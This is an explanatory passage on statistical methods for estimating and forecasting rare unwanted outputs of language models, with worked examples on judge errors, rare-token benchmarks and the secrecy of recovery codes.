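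An automatic judge classified the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, its errors alone would produce at least one hit for 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests a lower error rate. Even if all of Olmo's hits were false, the rate would be only about one in 50,000, which would produce false hits on about 18% of Llama's requests. Unless the judge made far more mistakes on Llama's answers, most of the 74% of requests with hits for Llama must have at least one real hit.

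### Events too rare to sample

To show that an event happens less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need three billion runs in which it never happens. Researchers have looked for methods that need fewer runs, and they check these methods on events common enough to measure by brute force.

Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the standard benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed eight kinds of random input to very small models and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, measured with 2³² samples, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method under test could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. For an event with probability 10⁻⁷, plain sampling on that budget gives an estimate of zero 99.3% of the time, so a zero does little to distinguish that event from one with probability 10⁻²⁰.

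One group of methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then gives each occurrence a smaller weight to correct for this. The other group fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail. Both groups did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

But importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Counting the possible outputs therefore gives the right answer for this model.

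The ranking also depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark without this correction. The importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, while the best older extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but it scored worse than the older extrapolation method when they penalised underestimates heavily. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

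Even the reference values are uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 2³² samples contain about four hits, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

Later work covers longer outputs. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, where plain sampling would usually find nothing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, 95% of their estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Each estimate used 128 samples, after a training stage for each event. With plain sampling, 128 runs without the event would show only that its rate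 is probably below 2.3%.

These methods need access to the model's weights. The checks at 10⁻⁹ used small models and exactly defined events, so they don't show that an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for a vaguely defined harm in a frontier model would be as accurate.

### Forecasting from a small test

Rare events can also occur because a few prompts are much riskier than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. Their method assumes that −log Q, where Q is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, falls as a power of n.

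For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have shown no problem.

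Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

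These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Real users change their requests over time, and attackers do so on purpose.

A probability over prompts depends on which prompts are considered. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce excessively long answers, using only the models' replies, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. It generates its prompts from a second model's vocabulary, and replacing that model could change the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues say the results allow comparisons between models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

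### Tries, users and ways round

If an attacker gets k tries on each of U accounts, and S is the total probability of the k most likely secrets, the expected number of opened accounts is U × S. If the secrets are independent, a one-in-a-million chance per account gives the attacker a 63% chance of opening at least one of a million accounts.

For accidental outputs, each request i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the event, and the chance of at least one event is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). A few requests may account for almost all of the risk. If 999,000 requests each have a probability of 10⁻⁹ and 1,000 each have a probability of 10⁻³, the expected number of events is about one, and the 999,000 contribute only a thousandth of it. Testing a typical request would miss nearly all of the risk. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no hostile intent, could change its probability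 by several orders of magnitude.

A good result covers only guessing, so the evaluator also has to look for ways to bypass the secret. If one of them works one time in a hundred, it makes no practical difference whether the chance of a correct guess is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a company sends recovery codes to customers who have lost their passwords, and its documentation says, "The code has 16 characters, so it is safe." Nobody can test this, because it doesn't say how the company makes the codes or what an attacker can do. A version that someone could test is:

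> A cryptographic random generator picks each of the 16 characters independently and uniformly from 62 letters and digits. An attacker who knows this, but can't read customers' messages, gets ten tries on each of a million accounts. The chance of opening at least one account by guessing is below 10⁻²¹.

The number is 10⁷ ÷ 62¹⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻²². An auditor can read the program to confirm that it calls the generator, make an eleventh attempt to see whether the account locks, and look for another way to reset the password. Sampling some codes is also worthwhile because a repeat would reveal a serious fault, but finding no repeats would add little to the evidence from reading the program.

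If a language model writes the codes, the company can't make that statement. It could fix the model version, prompt and temperature, collect codes from fresh conversations and count repeats. But even if fifty codes had no repeats, one code could still make up 9% of the output. To show with 95% confidence that ten guesses would open an account at most one time in a million, the company could check that no code has a probability above one in ten million. That would take about 47 million codes without a repeat. Having the program call a random generator would be much easier.
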